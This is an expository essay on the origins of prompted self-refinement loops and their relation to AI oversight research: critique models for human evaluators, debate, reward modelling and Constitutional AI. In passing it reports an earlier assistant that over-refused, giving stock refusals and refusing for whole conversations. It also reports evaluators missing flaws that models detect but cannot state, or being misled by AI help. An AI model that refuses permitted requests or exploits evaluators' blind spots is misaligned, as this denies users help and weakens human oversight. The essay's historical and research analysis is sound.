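# Where prompted self-refinement came from and what it owes to research on AI oversight

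## The critique-and-revise loop and what a debt between research lines would mean

A critique-and-revise loop is a procedure for improving an AI language model's answers. The model drafts an answer, receives or writes a criticism of it, and then uses the criticism to write a new version, once or several times. At least seven groups of researchers published versions of the procedure between June 2022 and May 2023. The earliest paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), came from OpenAI and addressed scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge directly. Most of the later groups instead wanted to get better code, arithmetic and prose from existing models.

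By 2025 the loop was an established technique for raising performance. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways of using more computation when a model answers rather than during training. It classes refinement loops as "sequential scaling", where each attempt builds on the one before, as distinct from "parallel scaling", where the model produces many answers and some rule picks or combines them. A procedure that OpenAI's researchers studied as an aid to supervision is thus now a standard way to make models more capable. Whether the capability technique grew out of the supervision research or developed separately bears on a larger question, which is whether research meant to keep AI under human control also speeds AI up.

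### Models, prompts and training

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A prompt is the text a person gives the model to continue, such as a question, an instruction or half a program. In few-shot prompting, the prompt begins with a few examples of the task, each pairing an input with its desired output. The model picks up the pattern from these examples without any change to its weights.

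Fine-tuning does change the weights, because researchers train a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as summaries that people have written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has more steps. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. Researchers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the second. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write in *Constitutional AI* that this method typically uses tens of thousands of human judgements or more.

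A critique-and-revise loop can therefore come in two forms. A prompted method works through instructions and examples alone, and anyone with paid access to a model can run it. A trained method alters the weights, for instance by fine-tuning on critiques that people have written, and so needs the weights themselves or a company willing to adjust them. The main methods of 2022 and 2023, by the month in which each first appeared, are these:

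- June 2022: Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned models to criticise summaries and to revise them.
- December 2022: Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had a model criticise and revise its own answers against written principles, then trained on the results. The critique-and-revise part goes by the name of constitutional revision.
- March 2023: Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had a model write notes on its failed attempts and try again.
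- March 2023: Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model to draft, criticise and revise.
- March 2023: Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, introduced RCI, in which the model "recursively criticizes and improves" its output.
- April 2023: Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, did the same for computer code, a method they call Self-Debugging.
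- May 2023: Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, gave the model a search engine and a code interpreter to check its drafts with.

All five methods from 2023 are prompted, and their vocabulary varies more than their designs do. Some groups call a critique "feedback", and some call a revision "refinement" or "correction".

### The four parts of the loop

Any version of the loop has to specify who drafts, where the criticism comes from, who revises, and when the cycle stops. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of this literature, divides the procedure into initial response, feedback and refinement. The stopping rule should be added to those three, because continuing to revise a correct answer can make it wrong.

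In the prompted methods the same model usually does the drafting and the revising. Self-Refine is the barest case. Write *M* for the model, *x* for the task, and ‖ for joining pieces of text end to end. The loop is then three lines, each with its own prompt *p*:

- draft: *y*₀ = *M*(*p*_draft ‖ *x*)
- critique: *c*ₜ = *M*(*p*_critique ‖ *x* ‖ *y*ₜ)
- revision: *y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*p*_revise ‖ *x* ‖ *y*₀ ‖ *c*₀ ‖ … ‖ *y*ₜ ‖ *c*ₜ)

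The same model runs every step, and only the prompt changes. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the revision prompt has to include all the earlier drafts and critiques. Each critique is only more text in that prompt, so the revision step works the same way no matter who or what wrote the critique.

Some experiments leave out the critique and ask only for a better draft. This is called direct revision, and it serves as a baseline. If it works as well as revision with a critique, the critique has added nothing. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on both kinds of revision to make this comparison.

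Stopping rules differ a good deal. Madaan and colleagues allow at most four rounds and stop earlier if the critique indicates that the draft is good enough. Chen and colleagues stop when the feedback marks the program as correct or the permitted turns run out. On factual questions, Gou and colleagues allow three corrections and stop sooner if two in a row leave the answer unchanged. In their main tests on arithmetic and common-sense questions, Kim and colleagues ended the loop as soon as the output matched the known right answer. That amounts to an oracle setting, in which the loop learns whether a draft is wrong and so never changes a correct one. In ordinary use, the right answer usually isn't available to check against. When Kim and colleagues removed it, the model tended to find fault with correct answers, and on some of the tests it did worse than with no loop.

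### One function, four sources of criticism

Madaan and colleagues illustrate Self-Refine with a short Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. With a few invented variations the same function can show what the other methods do. Here is the draft, with the function renamed:

```
def total(n):
    res = 0
    for i in range(n + 1):
        res += i
    return res
```

It is correct. Given 5, it returns 15. But it performs one addition for every number up to *n*, so a large *n* takes a long time.

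Suppose the criticism comes from the model itself. A second prompt shows it the draft and asks for feedback, and it writes that the code is slow because it uses brute force, and that the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 would be better. A third prompt asks for a revision. The new function is a single line, `return (n * (n + 1)) // 2`, and takes hardly longer for a billion than for five. This is intrinsic self-correction, revision guided only by the model's own judgement. It is limited by that judgement, so a model that saw nothing wrong with the original loop would not have changed it.

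Suppose the draft mistakenly says `range(n)` instead of `range(n + 1)`. In Python that makes the count stop one short, so the function returns 10 when given 5. A programmer has supplied a unit test, which pairs an input with its correct output. The computer runs the test and adds the result, "expected 15, got 10", to the prompt, and the model corrects the count. This is external feedback because the test result gives the model a fact it did not have. The model still has to work out why the answer was too low, and Chen and colleagues add a step in which it explains its code line by line, much as programmers sometimes explain a bug to a rubber duck. A test also catches only the problems it checks for. The slow version returns 15 too, so a loop driven by this test would have stopped at once and left it slow.

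A critique can also be based on a written principle, such as a general rule that code should refuse any input for which it has no meaningful answer. A prompt gives the model the fast version and this rule, and asks how the code falls short. The model points out that `total(-3)` returns 3, although there is no such thing as the sum from 1 to −3. (The slow version returned 0, which is no better justified.) A further prompt asks for a rewrite that complies, and the revised function raises an error for negative numbers. Here a person chose the standard, and the model judged the code against it. Bai and colleagues divided the work in the same way for constitutional revision, though their principles concerned harmful answers rather than code, and the procedure drew a principle at random for each round.

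In the last case, the model uses a tool. It writes a command that runs the original slow draft with *n* set to a billion, and a code interpreter reports that no result has appeared after ten seconds. The model then writes a critique saying that the function is too slow, and puts in the formula. The final code is the same as in the intrinsic case, but the criticism is now based on a measurement. Unlike the unit test, the interpreter gave no verdict, only information that the model had asked for and then had to interpret. Gou and colleagues use a search engine in the same role for factual questions.

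In the notation above, nearly all of this happens in the line for *c*ₜ. Gou and colleagues' algorithm is very close to Self-Refine's, and the main change is that the critique step takes a set of tools as an extra input. Kamoi and colleagues also sort the literature largely by where the feedback comes from. Some methods fit this scheme less well. Reflexion makes a fresh attempt using its notes more than it edits a draft, and the two company methods of 2022 produce a changed model rather than a changed answer, as the prompted methods do. Still, the source of the criticism is most of what sets any new variant apart.

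### Four degrees of debt

When two research lines use the same procedure, the claim that the later line got it from the earlier one can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

| Degree | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | The earlier work came first | Dates of publication |
| Exposure | The later authors knew of it | A citation, shared colleagues, or their own account |
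| Adoption | They took something specific from it | A distinctive shared element, shared people who carried it over, or a statement that they built on it |
| Dependence | They would not have got there, or not so soon, without it | A judgement of what would have happened otherwise |

It is usually easy to tell which paper came first, but papers in this field change after release. Reflexion first appeared in March 2023, and the reference list of its current version includes Self-Debugging, which came out in April. Madaan and colleagues cite Reflexion under an older subtitle and with a shorter list of authors. A reference list therefore reflects what the authors knew by their latest revision, which may be months after they had the idea.

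Citations are the usual evidence of exposure, but they are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 researchers across the academic disciplines how much the references in their own published papers, 17,154 in all, had influenced the research choices in those papers, on a scale from "very minor" to "very major". In 54 per cent of cases the answer fell in the bottom two grades, meaning that without the reference the paper would have been much the same, or only a small part of it, such as a sentence or two in the discussion, would have differed. The researchers had come across about 58 per cent of the references before the project began or early in it, and the rest later, when they had already made many of the main choices. The chance of major influence rose only modestly with a reference's citation count,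 from about 6 per cent for a reference with a single citation to about 16 per cent for one with a thousand.

Those figures are not specific to machine learning. *All Fingers are not Equal* (2016), which is closer to the subject, used a collection of computational-linguistics papers to test a way of predicting influence. Researchers rated only about 16 per cent of the references in a few selected papers of their own as highly influential. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with those figures.

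A missing citation is also weak evidence. Reflexion cites neither the OpenAI critique paper nor *Constitutional AI*, so its reference list gives no direct sign of exposure to either. But it does cite Self-Refine and the RCI paper, which were written by people who knew both of the uncited papers, so ideas from those two could have reached Reflexion indirectly.

Most of the difficulty lies in telling exposure from adoption, and Self-Refine is a good test. Madaan and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues more than once, so they knew the work, at least by the time of the current version. But the citations appear in a survey of earlier uses of feedback and in two comparison tables meant to set Self-Refine apart, and citing a paper for contrast shows only exposure. One table lists the OpenAI models as "learned refiners", which need training, while Self-Refine needs only examples in a prompt.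 For the idea itself, Madaan and colleagues point to how people redraft their writing, and they name a different paper, on trained correctors, as possibly the closest to their own.

A contrast with earlier work may hide a debt to it, since authors have every reason to stress how their work differs from a predecessor's. But showing that one line of research adopted the loop from another would require a shared element too specific to be coincidence, such as a borrowed prompt, a reused dataset or an unusual step in the procedure. Criticising a draft and then rewriting it is too general to count, since teachers have long asked pupils to do this with their essays.

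Kim and colleagues, by contrast, cite research on self-critique, including *Constitutional AI* and the OpenAI paper, for the finding that language models can detect errors in their own output. They then immediately write, "In light of this, we introduce a simple reasoning architecture". By their own account, they adopted a particular finding and their method follows from it.

Self-Debugging falls somewhere between adoption and contrast. Chen and colleagues cite both company papers for progress in getting models to criticise themselves, but remark that nobody had yet shown such feedback to work for code. They say they drew inspiration from these observations and from another, that models can describe their own solutions well. Their method relies on such descriptions. It could count as weak adoption or as another contrast, depending on which observation mattered more to them, and the paper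 doesn't say which did.

Asking the authors would not wholly settle whether one line of research owes a debt to another. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) defines an influential reference as one that the citing authors call influential, but acknowledges that authors may not notice a paper's influence on their thinking, or may not admit it out of professional jealousy. The study still relies on their testimony because it has no better evidence.

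Dependence is harder still to prove, and historians of ideas have argued over it for decades. Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish critique of the habit of explaining ideas by their influences, takes three conditions for proof from the historian Quentin Skinner: the two doctrines must be alike, the later thinker must not have got the doctrine from anybody else, and the later thinker must not have been able to reach it independently. Hyrkkänen adds that the supposed source must actually have come first, and concludes that in practice nobody can prove influence to this standard.

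Hyrkkänen's example is Eduard Bernstein, a German Marxist who lived in London from 1888 and turned to gradual reform in the 1890s. The Fabians, a society of English reformist socialists, already held similar views, and Bernstein went to their lectures. He denied that he had modeled his views on theirs, but most historians concluded that the Fabians had converted him and that the denial was politically convenient. Yet there were many reformists across the capitalist world at the time, and Hyrkkänen finds it more fruitful to suppose that they were all responding to the same problems. The Fabians held their views first, Bernstein had heard them, and his own views were similar, but whether he got them from the Fabians remained an open question.

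Critique-and-revise loops are better documented than Bernstein's case. The papers are dated, their reference lists are public, and the whole episode lasted less than a year. Hyrkkänen's standard of proof is therefore stricter than necessary here, and we only need to judge how likely dependence is. Dependence is more likely if the authors acknowledge it, if the groups shared staff, or if a long gap closed only once the earlier work came out. It is less likely if the idea was available from other sources or if several groups reached it at about the same time. RCI and Self-Refine appeared in the same month with much the same pair of instructions, to find what is wrong and then improve it. Kim and colleagues credit research on self-critique for RCI, and Madaan and colleagues credit the way people write for Self-Refine. If both accounts are accurate, researchers could arrive at the loop without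 starting from oversight research.

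## Critiques written to help human evaluators

Oversight researchers wanted critiques to help the person who has to decide whether an answer is good, who hardly figures in the self-refinement loops of 2023. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on that person's judgement. If the people comparing answers overlook a certain kind of mistake, training rewards answers that contain it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the post that announced the work of Saunders and colleagues, gives two examples of tasks that are hard for people, spotting every bug in a codebase and spotting every factual error in a long essay. A model trained on such judgements may learn to write answers that look good but contain errors people keep missing.

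A critique helps because checking a flaw that somebody has pointed out is usually much easier than finding it. For example, a reviewer reading several thousand lines of unfamiliar code could easily miss the bug in the version of `total` that has `range(n)` where it should have `range(n + 1)`. With a note that the count stops one short, the reviewer can test the claim in a minute by working out that `total(1)` returns 0. The same check would show if the note were mistaken, so the reviewer doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it.

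### Three proposals from 2018

The idea of using AI to help people judge AI came before language models that could do it. Saunders and colleagues trace it to three 2018 proposals by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind.

The first such method was debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* for answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice. Two AI systems are trained to argue against each other in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning. In the paper's example, two systems called Alice and Bob are asked where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks, so the judge can weigh the passport problem without having thought of it. The scheme depends on the empirical claim that in such a contest "it is harder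 to lie than to refute a lie".

In iterated amplification, the person gets help by breaking a hard question into easier ones, passing those to copies of the current model, and combining the replies. The model then trains on the combined answers, and the improved model helps in the next round. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes this method and tests it only on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program playing the person's part.

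Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge unaided, then use it to help them judge a more capable system, and repeat the process with increasingly capable systems. To train an AI to write a fantasy novel, for instance, the evaluator would have other AI systems summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The proposal assumes that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are an exception, but argue that the assumption holds if the evaluator also asks for an explanation.

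Irving and colleagues explain what an opponent adds with an analogy from the theory of computation. Write *q* for the question, *x* for an answer and *H* for the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning approval. Ordinary human feedback can train a system to find an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. Once an opponent may raise any objection *y*, the system has to find an answer that survives all of them:

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

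In words, there is an *x* such that for every *y* the judge still approves. Most computer scientists believe that this second form can express some problems that the first cannot, and that each further round, with objections to the objections, extends the range again. Saunders and colleagues adopt this argument in an appendix and conclude that critiques are an especially natural form of help. On this view, an answer is good if nobody can raise an objection that the judge would recognise as sound.

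All three proposals help the evaluator. None of them has the model rewrite its answer after reading an objection, and debate penalises doing so. If Alice responds to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because the judge is deciding whether her first answer holds up. So later researchers could have taken the idea of critique from the 2018 papers, but not the idea of revision.

The OpenAI critique paper clearly adopts these proposals, in the sense set out earlier. Its introduction explicitly presents critiques as a simple case of the help that all three describe, and its senior author, Jan Leike, also wrote the recursive reward modelling paper.

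### Six tasks in one model

Saunders and colleagues worked mainly on topic-based summarisation, in which the model summarises one aspect of a passage. In one example, the passage is a story about a quiet king named Steve, and the question is about the story's setting. The answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revision places the kingdom in Minecraft.

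They fine-tuned each model on six tasks together:

| Task | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Question | A summary |
| Detect a flaw | Question, answer | Yes or no |
| Critique | Question, answer | A statement of what is wrong |
| Judge a critique | Question, answer, critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |
| Revise with a critique | Question, answer, critique | A new answer that deals with the critique |
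| Revise directly | Question, answer | A better answer |

The researchers trained one model on all six tasks so that the critic would be as capable as the writer. If the same weights do both jobs, the critic should be able to find any mistake the writer can in some sense recognize. The probability the model gave to "yes" on the two yes-or-no tasks also provided scores for how likely an answer was to contain a flaw and how helpful a critique was likely to be. Both scores were very important in the revision experiment.

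For the training examples, contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions with summaries, on over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, and then reviewed the models' answers. The training data for the summarisation task alone included about 15,000 critiques, 42,000 judgements of critiques and 14,000 revisions. A contractor reviewing an answer listed its faults roughly in order of severity and rewrote the answer after each one, starting from the previous rewrite. The human examples therefore already followed a repeated critique-and-revise loop, although the models learned each step separately. To teach direct revision, the researchers removed the critique from half of the revision examples.

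### Did the critiques help people?

In the main experiment, contractors received a summary and had to list as many faults as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the best model, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click. Some summaries were written by the model, some by people doing the task honestly, and some by people who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

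Contractors working alone found something to criticise in 54 per cent of the model's summaries, and those with help did so in 78 per cent. With help, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and the time contractors took hardly changed.

People shown eight complaints may accept some that are petty or wrong, so more criticism doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. The misleading summaries made it possible to check this, because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Contractors found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time when working alone and 45 per cent of the time with help. The writers also judged whether the contractors' critiques were valid, and accepted 71 per cent of those made with help and 73 per cent of those made without, so the additional critiques were about as sound as the rest.

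This is good evidence that the critiques helped people find flaws, but the evidence that they helped people reach the right verdict is much weaker. Saunders and colleagues had first tried giving critiques to contractors who were choosing between two answers, as they do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human-written critiques made those choices more accurate, as judged against the pooled opinion of five people. Model-written critiques brought a small improvement that could have been noise, and the team dropped the design. The task may also have been too easy for critiques to help much, since people can check one of these summaries in about ten minutes.

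Later studies of other kinds of AI help are a reason for caution. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports on research from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers. An AI assistant made little difference to their overall accuracy, but when the answer was wrong, people caught the error 36.7 per cent of the time alone and 20.6 per cent of the time with help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a milder version of the pattern. Showing people a model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 points where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong. Neither study tested trained critics like OpenAI's, and the planted-flaw result did not show this kind of harm. Still, help that improves accuracy on average can make people worse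 at catching the AI's errors, which are the cases that matter for oversight.

Saunders and colleagues found that their model could not put into words every flaw it could detect in summaries. They had the model write two summaries and chose between them using either the model's own flaw score or its critiques, with people judging how serious each critique was. Choosing by the score gave better summaries, and the gap did not close as models grew. The critiques did better on two simpler tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering multiple-choice reading questions, perhaps because a checker with access to the right answers confirmed each one. The result on summaries is a problem for oversight because a human evaluator gets no help from a flaw that the model detects but cannot describe.

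Saunders and colleagues also tested a model with no training in criticism. It was of the InstructGPT type, OpenAI's line of models tuned with human feedback to follow instructions. They prompted it to write critiques, sometimes with a few examples and sometimes with an instruction alone. People found its critiques helpful less often than those of the trained critic, and both fell well short of critiques written by people. But the team called the untrained model's critiques surprisingly helpful, and pointed out that the publicly available InstructGPT models could already do this. So by June 2022, anyone with paid access could get a usable critique from a prompt, and OpenAI had published that finding.

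### Revision as a test of the critiques

Saunders and colleagues introduced their revision experiment as another way to check whether the critiques were any good. They compared several ways of improving on a single draft, including direct revision as a baseline:

- Best-of-8 sampling: the model writes eight summaries from scratch and keeps the one with the lowest flaw score.
- Direct revision: the model rewrites the draft without a critique.
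- Critique-based revision: the model writes one critique and then a rewrite that addresses it.
- Critique-based revision with selection: the model writes several critiques, keeps the one with the highest helpfulness score, and rewrites the draft once in response.

A rewrite replaced the draft only if the model gave it a better flaw score, so the model could in effect leave the draft unchanged. People then compared the results with the original draft.

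With the larger models, both kinds of revision clearly beat the draft. Critique-based revision appeared to beat direct revision too, but only when the model selected the critique from several. A single unselected critique added little. In an Alignment Forum post on the paper, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team judges from the graphs that one critique did perhaps slightly better than simply asking for an improvement, and that selected critiques did noticeably better. He or she puts the win rate over the original drafts at about 60 per cent and calls this suggestive but not decisive.

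Small models gained almost nothing from revising. When Saunders and colleagues took away the option of keeping the draft, the small models' critique-based rewrites were exceptionally bad. The paper therefore gives one reason, unrelated to oversight, why the self-refinement loop appeared when it did. The researchers thought that models had only recently become large enough to criticise realistic work.

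Critiques did less well when compared with other methods at equal compute. To revise with a selected critique, the model writes one draft, eight critiques and one rewrite, which takes roughly as much computation as writing eight summaries for best-of-8 sampling. The two methods performed about equally well. The team was mildly surprised that critiques did even this well, since a model that revises can't escape a poor draft by starting afresh. They then applied selection to direct revision, having the model write eight rewrites of the same draft without critiques and keep the best. This looked like an even stronger baseline, and possibly better than revising with critiques. Their heading for the result is "Using critiques may not be competitive if controlling for compute."

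OpenAI's post reported that large models improved their answers with their own critiques, and that better critiques led to better improvements than worse critiques or none. It left out the paper's comparison at equal compute, so a researcher who read only the post would have had a more favourable impression of the method than one who read the whole paper.

Saunders and colleagues chose among critiques using a helpfulness score trained on tens of thousands of human judgements. The prompted loops of 2023 had no such scorer. Self-Refine, for example, writes one critique per round and acts on it. This most resembles the version of OpenAI's experiment in which a critique added little, so the published result only weakly supported the procedure that later spread. Anyone who took the idea from the OpenAI paper must have expected stronger models to do better, or paid more attention to the general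 finding than to its conditions.

The paper did not try repeated revision, though its list of future work mentions several rounds of it, combined with selecting the best of many samples, as something that "one could do". An appendix comparing revision with other ways of training models on human judgement gives a reason for the low priority. If people train a model by editing its answers until they can find nothing more to improve, they have to produce good answers themselves, which they cannot do on the hardest tasks. Saunders and colleagues expected this technique to become less useful as models grew more capable, but thought it might still be very powerful where the limit was the model's computation rather than the person's. Although the appendix concerns training with human editors rather than a model revising alone, its reasoning suggests that repeated revision can get more out of a model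 but is unlikely to help much with supervising it.

### Where the revising came from

Saunders and colleagues mostly credit work on revision to researchers outside oversight. Their related-work section lists studies in which people's comments in ordinary language improved a model's output in computer vision, summarisation and program synthesis (the automatic writing of code). The two on program synthesis are a 2020 method by Ahmed Elgohary and colleagues for correcting database queries by telling the system what is wrong with them, and a 2021 study of code generation by Jacob Austin and colleagues. The section also cites a 2021 paper by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, who tested whether large language models could fix security holes in code.

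The last item is the January 2022 chain-of-thought paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, which the OpenAI team describes as proposing to use language models' own outputs to improve their answers on maths word problems. In that method a model writes out its reasoning step by step before answering, but it does not criticise or rewrite a draft. The team presumably included the paper because the model makes use of text it has just written, and elsewhere they cite it as supporting evidence that models can use critiques. So in June 2022 the team, which was working on the oversight version of the loop, already regarded it as related to code repair and step-by-step reasoning.

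The summarisation study on their list is the closest to their own experiment. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, first released their paper in April 2022, two months before OpenAI's. Most of them were at New York University. They objected to the standard way of learning from human feedback because a choice between two answers conveys very little, whereas a written comment can say what is wrong and what to do about it. Their procedure has four steps:

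1. A model writes an answer and a person writes feedback on it.
2. The model, given the original task, its answer and the feedback, writes 20 revised versions.
3. A program picks the revision whose meaning is closest to the feedback, using numerical representations of both texts. The rationale is that feedback often describes what the ideal answer would contain.
4. The researchers fine-tune a model on the chosen revisions, so that it writes better first drafts without anyone's help.

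They first tested whether models could act on feedback by asking them to delete particular offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, has about 175 billion weights and did this exactly right in 38.5 per cent of cases. The next largest, with roughly 7 billion, succeeded in 8.7 per cent, and the two smallest in about 1 per cent. Like the OpenAI team, they found that revising worked only at large scale.

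They then had InstructGPT summarise 100 Reddit posts, wrote feedback on each summary, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the selected revisions. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to those the Reddit users had written 51 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first drafts and 35 per cent for InstructGPT itself. The test covered only 100 posts, with a margin of about five points either way, and one of the researchers did the judging. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim of human-level summaries. A separate check shows more directly that the feedback mattered. The selected revisions used at least one of its points 72 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for revisions made without seeing it.

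Revision with feedback may have a smaller advantage over direct revision than the 2022 results suggest. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), a follow-up with many more annotators, found that revision with human feedback won 63.9 per cent of comparisons and revision without it 59.4 per cent. To explain the difference, the paper notes that the 2022 researchers had written the feedback themselves, under instructions to say how the summary should improve.

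Steps 1 and 2 form a critique-and-revise loop in which a human writes the critique and the model revises by prompting alone. The prompt contains a text, a summary and some feedback, with an instruction to write an improved summary that incorporates the feedback. Scheurer and colleagues had thus published prompted revision in April 2022, and Saunders and colleagues published prompted critique in June. Together the two papers contained every part of the prompted loop, though neither combined the two prompts. Both groups were mainly interested in training. Scheurer's group wanted to get better training data from people's comments, and Saunders's group wanted better human judgements to train on.

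The two groups were also in touch. Saunders and colleagues thank four of the New York group, Ethan Perez, Jérémy Scheurer, Angelica Chen and Jon Ander Campos, for discussions about the project. In the November 2022 version of its paper, the New York group thanks Jeff Wu, one of the three lead authors at OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper, and OpenAI for free access to its models. That version doesn't cite the OpenAI critique paper, however. By December Perez was also among the many authors of *Constitutional AI*, so at least one person brought experience of revising from language feedback to Anthropic's version of the loop.

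### Critics after 2022

OpenAI's later critic models still wrote for human readers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model named CriticGPT to review code, using human feedback and programs in which contractors had planted bugs. When the bugs had occurred naturally, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63 per cent of cases. By October 2025, a code reviewer that grew out of that work was checking more than 100,000 external code changes a day, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

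McAleese and colleagues also divide the earlier literature into "two distinct lines of past work". They put *Constitutional AI*, RCI and Self-Debugging under self-correction, which uses more computation to improve the model's answer. They place their own project under scalable oversight, which tries to improve the human judge. They name the 2022 critique paper as the project's closest predecessor but don't mention that paper's revision experiment, which belongs as much to self-correction as to scalable oversight.

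The separation has since weakened. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weaker model criticise a stronger one, which then revises its answer. The paper reports that this improves the stronger model's answers, and that training on the results improves the model as well. It presents the method as scalable oversight, on the grounds that a weak supervisor may find it easier to write a useful critique than to label or judge the answer. The critique goes to the model, as in Self-Refine, and the weaker critic stands in for the human overseer.

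## Constitutional revision

Six months after the OpenAI critique paper, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model critiques and revises its own answers without a human evaluator reading the critiques. Bai and colleagues wanted to train an assistant to turn down harmful requests without having people label harmful answers. Their earlier assistant, trained on such labels, had become evasive because crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies. It answered many sensitive questions with a stock refusal, and after one objectionable question it could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. Constitutional AI replaces the labels for harm with a short list of written principles, which the paper calls a constitution.

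### From a harmful draft to a training example

The supervised stage begins with a model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback about helpfulness only. Such a model follows instructions well, including bad ones. For each request, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply. In the paper's example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which the researchers made up.
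2. In a fixed critique request, the researchers ask the model to identify anything harmful, unethical, toxic or illegal in its last answer. The model writes that breaking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
3. In a matching revision request, they ask it to rewrite the answer without any such content. The model now advises strongly against the idea and warns the user of legal trouble.
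4. The revised answer takes the place of the draft, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with a new pair of requests, for four rounds in all.
5. The researchers pair the original request with each of the four revised answers and fine-tune a model on the pairs.

Each principle pairs a critique request with a matching revision request. The team wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each round. Many are near-duplicates about harm in general. Others are narrower, such as those about misogyny, whether an answer suits young children, or whether a sensitive friend or therapist might have given it. Bai and colleagues write that they chose the principles in "a fairly ad hoc manner".

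In the notation used earlier for Self-Refine, with *i* for the principle drawn and *e* for a fixed set of worked examples, a round looks like this:

- critique: *c*ₜ = *M*(*e* ‖ *x* ‖ *y*ₜ ‖ *p*_critique,*i*)
- revision: *y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*e* ‖ *x* ‖ *y*ₜ ‖ *c*ₜ ‖ *p*_revise,*i*)

Unlike in Self-Refine, each round starts from the latest answer alone.

Bai and colleagues put several complete worked examples, all in the same format, at the front of the prompt because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse. In one example, a user plans to set fire to his boss's car, the draft already advises against it, the critique finds no fault, and the revision repeats the draft word for word. This shows the model that it may leave a good answer alone, which matters because the loop always runs for four rounds. Another example does not involve harm. The draft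 explains an oddity in Mercury's orbit, the critique questions a date, a formula and a theorem in it, and the revision claims less. The team included it for variety, but it is the only example in the set that makes an ordinary answer more accurate, which is what the loops of 2023 mostly did.

The team ran the loop on 182,831 requests. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them in red-teaming sessions, where people try to get a model to give harmful replies, and a model had written the other 140,335 by imitating examples. Four rounds of revision per request produced about 730,000 revised answers. The team then fine-tuned a fresh model on these answers, and added about 270,000 answers to ordinary requests so that it would stay useful.

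In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a model picks the better answer in each pair according to a principle. Those choices replace human judgements of harm in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, while people still judge helpfulness.

### What the revisions changed

Bai and colleagues scored the answers from each round with models trained to predict human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. A model trained on both kinds of judgement also gave later revisions higher scores. The fall in helpfulness is unsurprising, since revisions often decline requests that the drafts fulfilled. The team warns that such scores become less reliable at the high end, where the later revisions score. When they read the answers, they found that the first revision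 almost always removed most of the harm and that later gains were harder to see.

One of the paper's longer examples suggests why. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the draft offers tips. The first revision condemns theft and suggests food banks and assistance programmes. The second critique calls this answer perfect, and the second revision barely changes it. The third critique faults the answer for not saying that theft is illegal, although its opening sentence already does. The fourth critique, apparently based on the principle about young children, is that mentioning illegality may be too intense for them, so the final revision drops the legal point that the third round had reinforced. Because principles are drawn at random and each round has no memory of earlier ones, a later round can undo an earlier round's changes.

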